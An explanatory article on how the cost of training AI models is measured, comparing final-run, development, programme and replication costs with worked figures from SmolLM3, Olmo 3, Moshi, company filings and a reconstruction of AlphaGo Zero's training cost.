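# Final-run cost and total development cost in measuring AI progress

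## What does it mean to put a price on a trained model?

The training cost of an AI model is what its developer spends to produce it, before anyone uses it. Economists and policy researchers use these figures to track the field's growth and judge who can still afford to take part. Published costs for the same model can differ twentyfold without anyone having made an error, because the people who publish them may have counted different activities or priced an hour of computing differently. Headlines rarely give enough detail to tell which.

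### How a model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model in short pieces (tokens), measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the parameters a little to reduce the error. Developers do this on clusters of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and measure the work in GPU-hours (one chip used for one hour) and FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Training the largest models takes well over 10^24 FLOPs.

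Developers run many smaller experiments before the final training run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of this work. The company, which hosts and publishes open models, was building SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Its team started with a proven design from Meta's Llama family and the recipe for its own previous model, then tested changes one at a time. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which are trial runs that change or remove one component to see how much it matters. The standard ablation trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Developers also run trials to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters). This process is called hyperparameter search.

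The next step is pre-training, a long run on a huge body of general text, which was 11 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. Hugging Face restarted that run after 1 trillion tokens because of a problem that the small trials had not revealed. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers make it useful through post-training. They train it on example answers and often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer then evaluates the model and releases it.

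The balance between these stages has shifted. When the research institute Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models, it assumed that their extra training took between 1% and 30% of the computing used to train the base model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for which more computing went to reinforcement learning than to pre-training. Pre-training used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours, while the main reinforcement-learning campaign used roughly 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours. A figure for "training" that covered only pre-training would leave out about two-thirds of the GPU-hours in those two stages.

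### Which activities to count

Final-run cost is the price of only the computing used in the final training run. The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that produces the released model, so it includes both pre-training and post-training. It excludes preparatory experiments, which people in the industry often call derisking runs.

Development cost is the final-run cost plus everything else the project paid for: experiments, failed runs, data generation and staff. Programme cost is the development cost plus the cost of the earlier systems the project built on. For example, SmolLM3's programme cost would include the work on the previous model whose recipe the team reused.

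Replication cost is what a second team would pay to reach the same result once the method is known. It is not one of the nested costs described above. The second team must pay for its own final run but can skip many of the experiments, so its total will usually fall between the first team's final-run cost and the first team's development cost. It may be even lower if chips have become cheaper in the meantime.

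Analysts differ on whether post-training counts as part of the final run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, grouped fine-tuning, a form of post-training, with the experiments and failed attempts that surround the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, counted post-training as part of the final run. For a model like Beam, this choice would determine which category most of the cost falls under.

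### From computing to dollars

Once the activities are settled, the arithmetic is short. If the developer has disclosed how many chips it used and for how long, then:

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Often the hours are unknown, but outsiders can estimate the number of arithmetic operations from the size of the model and of its training data. A common approximation for pre-training is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In that case:

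cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second the chip could perform in theory, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The whole fraction is an estimate of the GPU-hours.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as the tokens processed per second, times the operations each token requires, divided by the chip's peak speed. It is always below 100%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) attributes the loss to memory bandwidth, network delays and software overhead, and cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100 chips. Beam's pre-training reached only 21% when running steadily. But a chip with a higher peak can do more work at lower utilisation. Reflection's newer chips have more than twice the H100's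 peak, and at 21% utilisation each performed slightly more operations per second than each of Llama 3.1's chips.

Reflection AI published enough detail about Beam to check one formula against the other. The model uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and a steady utilisation of 21%, the second formula gives just under 2.0 million GPU-hours. The cluster was actually occupied for 3.2 million. Part of the gap comes from slow restarts, which lowered average utilisation to 18%. Most of the rest is lost time. Reflection AI counted 103 recoveries from interruptions, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that survived in the final model. The cluster was also doing other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. An outsider who guessed the steady utilisation correctly would still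 have underestimated the GPU-hours by about 40%.

In practice, outsiders have to guess both utilisation and price. Denain and Wu used 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and $1.50–$3.00 per GPU-hour. The same FLOP count costs 4.7 times as much at 15% utilisation and $3.00 per GPU-hour as it does at 35% and $1.50.

### What an hour of computing costs

The simplest price for a GPU-hour is the rent a cloud provider charges. It covers the chip, the machine around it, electricity, maintenance and the provider's profit. Because the rent includes this profit, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treated rental prices as an upper bound on what a developer actually pays.

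A developer that owns its machines pays no rent, but the machines lose value while they work. Amortised cost charges the run with that loss. The 2023 analysis spread the purchase price evenly over two years of use. Cottier and colleagues tied the loss to hardware progress instead. Chips for machine learning were improving in performance per dollar by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a machine that cost $100 would be worth about $72 a year later. For runs much shorter than a year, their formula is close to:

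amortised cost = value per chip at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. They then added the cost of electricity. For a new machine in constant use, the two-year rule gives an hourly charge about one and a half times as high as this formula does.

Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the machines, which remain available after the run ends. It measures how much capital a developer needs before it can start.

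Cottier and colleagues applied these methods to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They estimated that the final run cost about $40 million in amortised hardware and electricity. Amortised hardware for the whole development cost about $90 million, and the increase comes almost entirely from counting more activities. Buying the machines would have cost about $800 million. That figure covers the same machines as the $40 million estimate, but at their full purchase price instead of the share amortised to the final run.

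None of the three figures is audited, and the $90 million is less certain than it looks. Cottier and colleagues did not observe OpenAI's experiments, so they multiplied the computing used in the final run by a factor drawn from scattered reports about other models, with a median of 2.2 and a plausible range of 1.2 to 4. The $90 million also excludes staff costs. They expected their amortised estimates in general to be right to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs.

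Across the models in their study, the rental estimates were on average about twice as high as the amortised ones. Neither method is clearly closer to what developers paid. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, the rental method gave about $2 million and the amortised method $0.8–0.9 million, while the final run cost roughly $1.2 million, judging by the project's budget. For Meta's OPT-175B, the developers' logbook implied a cost of $1.98 million, which was much closer to the rental estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortised estimate of $0.7 million.

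These figures are now dated, and the twofold gap does not always hold. Epoch AI later estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million, about twelve times its amortised figure for GPT-4, and got the same result from rental prices as from depreciation plus power. Capital needs have grown too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion in May 2026, though that sum covers more than the computing hardware in the GPT-4 estimate.

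Rents also move in ways that a depreciation formula does not predict. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in the H100's rental price in the spring of 2026, though the chip had been on sale since 2022. By late November, rents for Nvidia chips were falling again, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. There is also no single market price on a given date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour with a median advertised rate of $3.53.

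### One invented model, several correct prices

Suppose a small team trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pre-training takes 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP. The team's GPUs have a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% utilisation, so each GPU-hour delivers 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. Pre-training therefore takes 100,000 GPU-hours, and post-training takes another 10,000. On 250 GPUs, the two stages together last about 18 days.

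Before that, the team had spent 60,000 GPU-hours on ablations and hyperparameter search, 30,000 on a run it abandoned, and 10,000 on generating training data. Six people, each paid $200,000 a year, worked on the project for half a year. They reused code, data and settings from the team's previous model, which had taken 100,000 GPU-hours and $500,000 in salaries. Later, a second team reproduced the result from the published method, using 130,000 GPU-hours and two people at the same salary for three months.

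Renting a chip costs $2.00 an hour. Buying one new, with its share of the servers and network, costs $25,000. Under Cottier and colleagues' formula, this hardware loses about $0.92 of value per hour, and adding $0.08 for electricity brings the amortised price to $1.00 an hour.

| Expenses counted | Rented chips | Owned chips, amortised |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Final-run cost | $220,000 | $110,000 |
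| All computing in the project | $420,000 | $210,000 |
| Development cost | $1,020,000 | $810,000 |
| Programme cost | $1,720,000 | $1,410,000 |
| Replication cost (second team) | $360,000 | $230,000 |

The acquisition cost is 250 × $25,000, or $6.25 million, which is 57 times the amortised final-run cost. The ratio is higher than GPT-4's because this run is so short that the machines lose less than 2% of their value during it. A newspaper could correctly report the model's cost as either $110,000 or $1.7 million.

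The final-run share is the final run's compute divided by all the compute used for the project's research and development, and it also depends on the unit. In GPU-hours, the invented team's share is 110,000 out of 210,000, or 52%. But Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If the team reached 40% utilisation in the final run but only 20% in its other work, the share would be 69% in FLOP.

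## How much larger is the whole cost than the final run?

The few developers that have published enough data report very different ratios. Hugging Face used about 1.6 times as much computing on SmolLM3 as the main training run required. For Olmo 3, another open language model, the ratio was 5.6, and for the speech model Moshi it was more than 25. Estimates from company accounts fall between 4 and 10. None of these ratios includes staff costs, which are roughly a quarter to a half of combined spending on computing and staff where analysts have been able to estimate them.

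A whole-to-final ratio is the final-run share turned upside down. If the ratio is 5, the final run used 20% of the computing.

### Early estimates

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, made one of the first full counts. They used the training logs of LISA, a 2018 model that labels the grammatical structure of sentences. Over 172 days, the LISA team launched 4,789 training jobs in 123 small hyperparameter searches. Some jobs crashed within three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. Together the jobs took 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running continuously for six months. Training one LISA model took 120 GPU-hours, so the whole project used about 2,000 times as many GPU-hours as a single training run. At cloud prices, one model cost $52–$175 to train and the whole project cost $103,000–$350,000.

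That ratio would be impractical for a large language model. A LISA run needed the equivalent of one GPU for five days, so the team could repeat it thousands of times. Two thousand repeats of SmolLM3's main run would take more than 550 million GPU-hours. Developers of large models therefore do most of their testing on much smaller runs.

Cottier and colleagues based their multiplier for GPT-4 on four pieces of evidence. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used about 14% as much computing as the largest, so the ratio of total to final-run computing was at least 1.14, before counting failed runs or other experiments. OPT-175B's developers estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, smaller models took about 63% of the total computing, which implies a ratio of 2.7. A study of Meta's AI infrastructure suggested a 1:2 ratio of experimentation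 to training, although it counted some tuning and retraining as training.

These cases led to the median of 2.2 and the range of 1.2 to 4. The upper end was based on a judgement that a developer might need several large trial runs before the final one. More recent records suggest that the range is too low for current models.

### Projects that logged their runs

According to Hugging Face's playbook, the main SmolLM3 run occupied 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours. Ablations took 69,120 GPU-hours for pre-training and 46,080 for mid-training, a later phase in which developers continue training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. The fault that forced the team to restart the main run accounted for another 46,080 GPU-hours. That included three days on all 384 GPUs, about as long as the discarded trillion tokens would have taken at the main run's pace.

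The total was 437,760 GPU-hours, so the main run's share was 63%. The playbook's table lists 15 days of pre-training ablations, but its text says 20, which would lower the share to 60%. The table also leaves out post-training, which is a bigger limitation. Olmo 3's records suggest that post-training involves a great deal of experimentation and fairly small final runs, so the main run's share of SmolLM3's full development compute was probably lower.

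Each of SmolLM3's trials used little compute because it was small. The standard ablation took about 288 GPU-hours, or a thousandth of the main run. The team also tested changes on the full 3-billion-parameter model, but with 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion, so each test would have taken about 1% of the main run's compute.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a much fuller account of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, and each size has an Instruct version, which follows instructions directly, and a Think version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Training and development took 8.34 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. The final runs for all four models used 1.49 million of those hours. The other 6.85 million, or 82.2%, went to hyperparameter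 searches, ablations, failed runs and tests of different data.

The proportions vary a good deal by stage:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
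| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference optimisation trains it to favour the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, some GPUs generate the model's attempts at a task while others use the results to adjust its parameters.

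Pre-training had the lowest proportion of experimental work, but it was so large that it still accounted for 41% of all GPU-hours outside the final runs. Mid-training accounted for another 35%. Its final runs were short, but the team tried many data mixtures and training schedules first.

The 8.34 million GPU-hours exclude the computing that generated synthetic training data, which took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer's less powerful AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues report those hours separately because an hour on one chip is not equivalent to an hour on the other. Using energy as a rough common unit, their figures imply about 1.9 gigawatt-hours for the final runs, 8.3 for the other training work and 2.0 for data generation. The final runs therefore used 19% of the energy without data generation and 16% with it.

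The final run made up a far smaller share of the total for Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model that holds spoken conversations in real time. The research lab Kyutai built it over nine months and gave its logs, including records of 3,534 training runs, to outside researchers. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that the project had used 3.26 million GPU-hours, less than 4% of which went to training the final models. Designing the architecture and tuning hyperparameters took 71%, ablations and safety analyses 11%, failed runs 10% and debugging 3.9%.

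Failed runs were common but usually short. Kyutai discarded 1,472 runs, or 42% of those it logged, and only four of them used more than one GPU-year. The 80 runs for ablations and safety analyses were much larger on average, and 13 of them used more than one GPU-year. Kyutai did most of this work after training the final model, to check its design choices, write the research paper and prepare for release. Some of it is arguably a cost of publishing Moshi rather than making it, but excluding all of it, 11% of the total, would barely change the final-run share.

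The total is incomplete. López-Rauhut and colleagues left out extra machines that Kyutai rented for three months, for lack of detailed records. They also excluded the collection, processing and storage of data.

The ratio of whole cost to final-run cost varied widely across Moshi's components. It was about 6.5 for the text model, Helium, which follows a well-established design, and about 40 for the main speech model, which was much more novel.

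### What company accounts suggest

Commercial developers rarely publish logs, so analysts use spending figures instead. Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs of each company's released models had cost, then divided that by the company's spending on computing for research and development (R&D) over a year. They did this for OpenAI and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

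A company pays for a final run some time before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with releases from a period that began and ended one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | R&D computing | Releases counted | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | $5 billion | April 2024–March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | January–December 2025 | 22.6% |
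| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024–September 2025 | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure combines leaked accounts with outside estimates. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024. It also recorded $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's portion of a larger sum spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. With a three-year spread, the total would be $6 billion and the final-run share about 8%. The leaked documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the end of the year were projections.

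GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated final-run cost. Epoch AI assumed OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs. The estimate for GPT-4.5 would be $130 million with every input at the bottom of its range and $1.2 billion with every input at the top. Those extremes are unlikely, but the 9.6% depends heavily on a few uncertain facts about one run.

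The MiniMax figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu put its final-run cost at between $5 million and $51 million, or 4% to 36% of MiniMax's R&D computing budget. Without the Hailuo models, their estimate of the company's final-run share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. They regard 12.2% as a lower bound because they could remove Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but not the experiments that led to them.

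Z.ai's final-run share of 12.3% may be too high, because the company's disclosed spending covers computing it bought from other firms but not the full cost of equipment it owned or leased. If it did much of its research on that equipment, the true share was lower.

Denain and Wu also apply the same GPU-hour price and utilisation rate to all of a company's models in each round of their simulation. An error in either would therefore raise or lower all the final-run costs together instead of averaging out. The utilisation they assume for reinforcement learning is also unclear, since the main text gives 5–20% and the appendix gives 1–10%. The lower range would make final runs more expensive and increase their share of the total cost.

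All three percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently and so perform fewer operations for the same money. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, a 9.6% share of spending would be a 17.5% share of FLOP. Morrison and colleagues cite the same difference in utilisation but mistakenly conclude that measuring in FLOP would widen the gap between final runs and other work.

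A company-wide share also differs somewhat from a share for one project. Some of OpenAI's spending in 2024 would have gone on basic research and early experiments for models released much later. This tends to reduce the final-run share at a fast-growing company, because current spending includes preparation for larger models whose final runs have not yet happened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2024 and again during 2025.

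The share of OpenAI's R&D computing spending that went to final runs may have fallen further in 2025. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released that year, used less computing in its final run than GPT-4.5 did. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. The share therefore fell unless OpenAI's other releases needed much larger final runs than those of the year before.

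Newer filings give better totals, but a total alone does not show the final run's share. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*). *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion. To calculate a final-run share from it, an analyst would have to separate research from the cost of serving customers, then estimate the cost of each released model's final run. Anthropic's computing commitments, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, do not help because they are promises to pay for future capacity, much of which may serve customers.

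SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, went public in June 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, so the total data-centre spending in its accounts would overstate the cost of its own models.

### Staff and data

Computing is only part of development cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers, engineers and managers accounted for 29–49% of the amortised development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including equity (company shares that employees receive as part of their pay). Without equity, the range was roughly a fifth to a third.

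No developer had disclosed these costs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated them from public information. They started with the number of people credited on each model's paper, which they put at 25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. They multiplied this by the share of a full-time job each person spent on the model, by annual pay and by the length of the project. They used salary websites to estimate annual pay at $210,000 to $690,000, with a median of $330,000. Most of that spread came from equity.

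The time each person spent on the model is harder to know. For every model except Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues assumed a median of 20% of a full-time job and a range of 5% to 80%. If staff accounted for 40% of a model's cost under the median assumption, doubling the time they spent on it would raise their share to 57%.

Gemini Ultra's 49% staff share is probably unusually high. Google designs its own AI chips and gets them more cheaply than other developers can buy GPUs, which makes staff a larger part of the total. The model's credits were also very long, at 941 people. Cottier and colleagues assumed that 428 of them typically spent about 1% of their time on the model, and warned that even this might be too high.

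The staff shares also depend on how much computing went into experiments. If staff made up 40% of a model's cost at the multiplier of 2.2, they would make up 21% at Olmo 3's ratio of 5.6, because the same people would have used about two and a half times as much computing.

Company accounts provide a check that does not rely on counting names. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 expenses of MiniMax and Z.ai, including pay in the form of shares:

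| Expense, in millions of dollars | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D computing | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 314 | 312 |

Staff made up 25% of the combined cost of staff and R&D computing at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Both figures are slightly below Cottier and colleagues' range, even though they may include pay for employees who did not work on models, such as sales staff.

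The table lists $142 million of R&D computing for MiniMax over nine months, but Denain and Wu used almost the same amount, $141 million, for twelve. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year than they assumed, and its final-run share was below 22.6%.

The large American developers' costs are harder to break down. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 puts the R&D part at about $19 billion in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). If R&D computing cost the projected $9 billion, the other $10 billion or so of R&D spending presumably went mostly to staff. That would make computing less than half of OpenAI's R&D costs, but the $9 billion and $19 billion figures come from different sources and may define R&D differently.

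Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses on press reports from before the company's IPO filing. The reports implied total expenses of $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion was R&D computing, $2.7 billion was computing for customers and $2.9 billion was staff and everything else. They also projected a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The filing later showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Operating losses include depreciation, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that Epoch AI's breakdown needs revising.

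Data is the least visible cost. Developers pay people to write example answers, rate a model's responses and check specialised material. Many of these workers are contractors, so they may not be listed in a paper's credits or counted in a company's staff costs. Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring data. In Epoch AI's breakdown, payments to contractors could fall under "other".

Developers can replace some of this labour with computing. The Olmo 3 team used Frontier to generate training data for several post-training stages. Kyutai trained a separate speech model to turn written scripts into spoken conversations, then used 20,000 hours of synthetic speech to teach Moshi to behave as an assistant. This spending appears in computing logs, but payments to human writers and raters do not. Two projects with the same data costs could therefore have quite different whole-to-final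 ratios.

### Why the ratios differ

| Project or company | Final-run share | Whole-to-final ratio | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 0.05% | 2,000 | GPU-hours |
| BLOOM | 37% | 2.7 | Computing |
| OPT-175B | About 50% | About 2 | Cost |
| SmolLM3, before post-training | 63% | 1.6 | GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 5.6 | GPU-hours |
| Moshi | Under 4% | Over 25 | GPU-hours |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 10 | Spending |
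| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.4 | Spending |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8.1 | Spending |

Some of this variation reflects real differences in how the developers worked, including the size of the final run. When a run is small, a team can repeat it many times at full scale, as the LISA team did. The same pattern appears within Olmo 3, where the ratio was 35 for preference optimisation, whose final runs took fewer than 2,000 GPU-hours, but only 3.2 for pre-training, whose final runs took 1.28 million.

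Novelty also matters, and Moshi provides the best evidence because one lab built all its components on the same kind of machine. The final run for Helium, the conventional text model, took about 70,000 GPU-hours, and the final pre-training run for the main speech model took about 45,000. Although the runs were similar in size, the ratio was 6.5 for Helium and about 26 for the speech model's pre-training. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to years of shared experience with text models. Researchers have studied how to predict the behaviour of large text models from small ones, so they can test many ideas at small scale. Kyutai had less research of this kind to draw on for speech and had to run more of its experiments at full scale.

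Kyutai's model for generating spoken conversations supports this explanation. It was a variant of the main speech model, so the team had already solved most of the design problems. Its final runs accounted for 8–11% of the computing used to develop it, compared with 1–4% for the different phases of the main model. Moshi's tokenizer, which converts sound into tokens and back, fits less well. López-Rauhut and colleagues describe it as one of the more standard components, yet its final run accounted for only 0.9% of its computing. That run was also very small, which may better explain the low share.

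If novelty raises the ratio, a company that follows others should need fewer experiments than one working at the frontier. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a firm conclusion.

In a 2025 study that focused on pre-training, Morrison and colleagues reported that experiments and other work outside the final runs took about 50% of the computing for earlier models. The share rose to 82.2% for Olmo 3, which they attribute to its additional training stages, each with its own data and settings to test. This explanation is plausible but seems incomplete. The experimental share was 68.5% for pre-training alone, so more than half of the increase would have occurred even without the other stages.

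The starting point of that comparison is also uncertain. López-Rauhut and colleagues interpret the 2025 study to mean that final training accounted for two-thirds of the total environmental impact, which would leave one-third for other work. The two readings would be consistent if the earlier experiments had used half as much computing as the final runs, because the experiments would then make up one-third of the total. In that case, the increase to 82.2% was larger than Morrison and colleagues say, and even more of it occurred within pre-training.

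The remaining differences come from which runs analysts count as final. Morrison and colleagues included the final runs for all four Olmo 3 models. Someone interested only in the 32-billion-parameter Think model would count 1.22 million GPU-hours as final, and the final-run share would fall from 17.8% to 14.6%. Cottier and colleagues treated the smaller versions of BLOOM as development work for the largest one. If those versions were useful products in their own right, their training runs would count as final too, and BLOOM's ratio would be far closer to 1.

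Sometimes two runs contribute to one model. During supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo 3 team trained the 32-billion-parameter model twice with different learning rates and merged the results. Both runs count as final because the released model contains parameters from each. If the team had kept only the better result, it would have spent the same amount, but the other run would have counted as an experiment.

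Unreleased models have a similar effect. If a company completes a large training run and does not release the model, the cost of the run stays in the R&D budget but does not count towards the final runs, so the final-run share falls. Denain and Wu also left out models that companies sold directly to customers without a public release. They expect this to make little difference, because these models were probably either smaller than the public ones or built from them with a little extra training.

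The ratio also depends on when a project starts. Kyutai built Moshi from scratch soon after the lab was founded, so the project's logs include most of the early exploration. At an established lab, researchers may have done that work for a previous model, and it will not appear in the new project's records. SmolLM3's ratio is low partly because its team inherited a tested design and recipe.

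## What did AlphaGo Zero cost, and how long did it take?

AlphaGo Zero is a program that taught itself to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described it in October 2017 and reported two training runs, one of three days and one of 40, but did not publish a cost. The best-known outside estimate for the longer run is about $35 million, though other estimates from the same evidence are as low as about $1 million. None of these figures includes the roughly three years of earlier work on Go.

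### How the program learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to decide which moves to explore. This procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, usually finds a much better move than the network does on its own.

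The program plays both sides of each game. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual winner (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of the winner, π is the search's move probabilities, and p is the network's. The last term discourages large parameters. Training moves the network's first guess towards the result of the search. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

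Three processes ran at the same time. The best network so far played games against itself in batches of 25,000. 64 GPUs and 19 ordinary servers trained a copy of the network on the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55%.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 3 days | About 40 days |
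| Training games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Network size | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Adjustments to the network | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Result after training | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The shorter run took 36 hours to surpass AlphaGo Lee, which defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master, a later version, won 60 online games against top professionals and lost none.

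Summaries often combine details from the two runs. One example comes from MIRI, the institute co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cited AlphaGo Zero in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. MIRI (2017) described the program in one sentence as using four TPUs (tensor processing units, AI chips designed by Google), becoming superhuman in three days and being the strongest version. The three days refer to the shorter run, but the strongest version came from the 40-day run. The finished program used four TPUs to play a match, and training took far more.

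DeepMind ended the run after 40 days partly for practical reasons. When a reader asked why it had stopped while the program was still improving, David Silver, who led the project, answered on Reddit that it was a question of people, resources and priorities.

### Rebuilding the $35 million estimate

DeepMind did not disclose how many machines played the training games. A University of Alberta course page lists the number and type of machines among the things outsiders do not know. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost? (2018)*, a blog post from March of that year, worked the number out from the games themselves. It took 0.4 seconds per move from DeepMind's paper and assumed that an average game lasts 211 moves. For the shorter run, the calculation is:

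- 4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds = 414 million seconds, or 114,878 machine-hours
- 114,878 machine-hours ÷ 72 hours = about 1,595 machines
- 1,595 machines × 4 TPUs = 6,380 TPUs
- 6,380 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 = about $3.0 million

The longer run used a network with twice as many layers, so the post assumed 0.8 seconds per move. With 29 million games, that gives 1.36 million machine-hours and a cost of $35.4 million.

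The number of days appears twice in this calculation and cancels out. Dividing by 72 hours gives the number of machines, and multiplying by 72 hours turns those machines back into machine-hours:

cost = games × moves × seconds per move ÷ 3,600 × TPUs per machine × price per TPU-hour

With half as many machines, the shorter run would have taken six days and cost the same. On a single four-TPU machine, it would have taken about 13 years, and the longer run about 155 years. The three-day training time therefore depended on how much hardware DeepMind had available as much as on how hard the task was.

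The estimated cluster size is plausible given the hardware used for AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017. AlphaZero applied a similar method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. According to Current Analysis' *The Chess Dominance of Google's AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips* (2017), AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 TPUs and trained its networks on another 64. DeepMind reported that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on one TPU.

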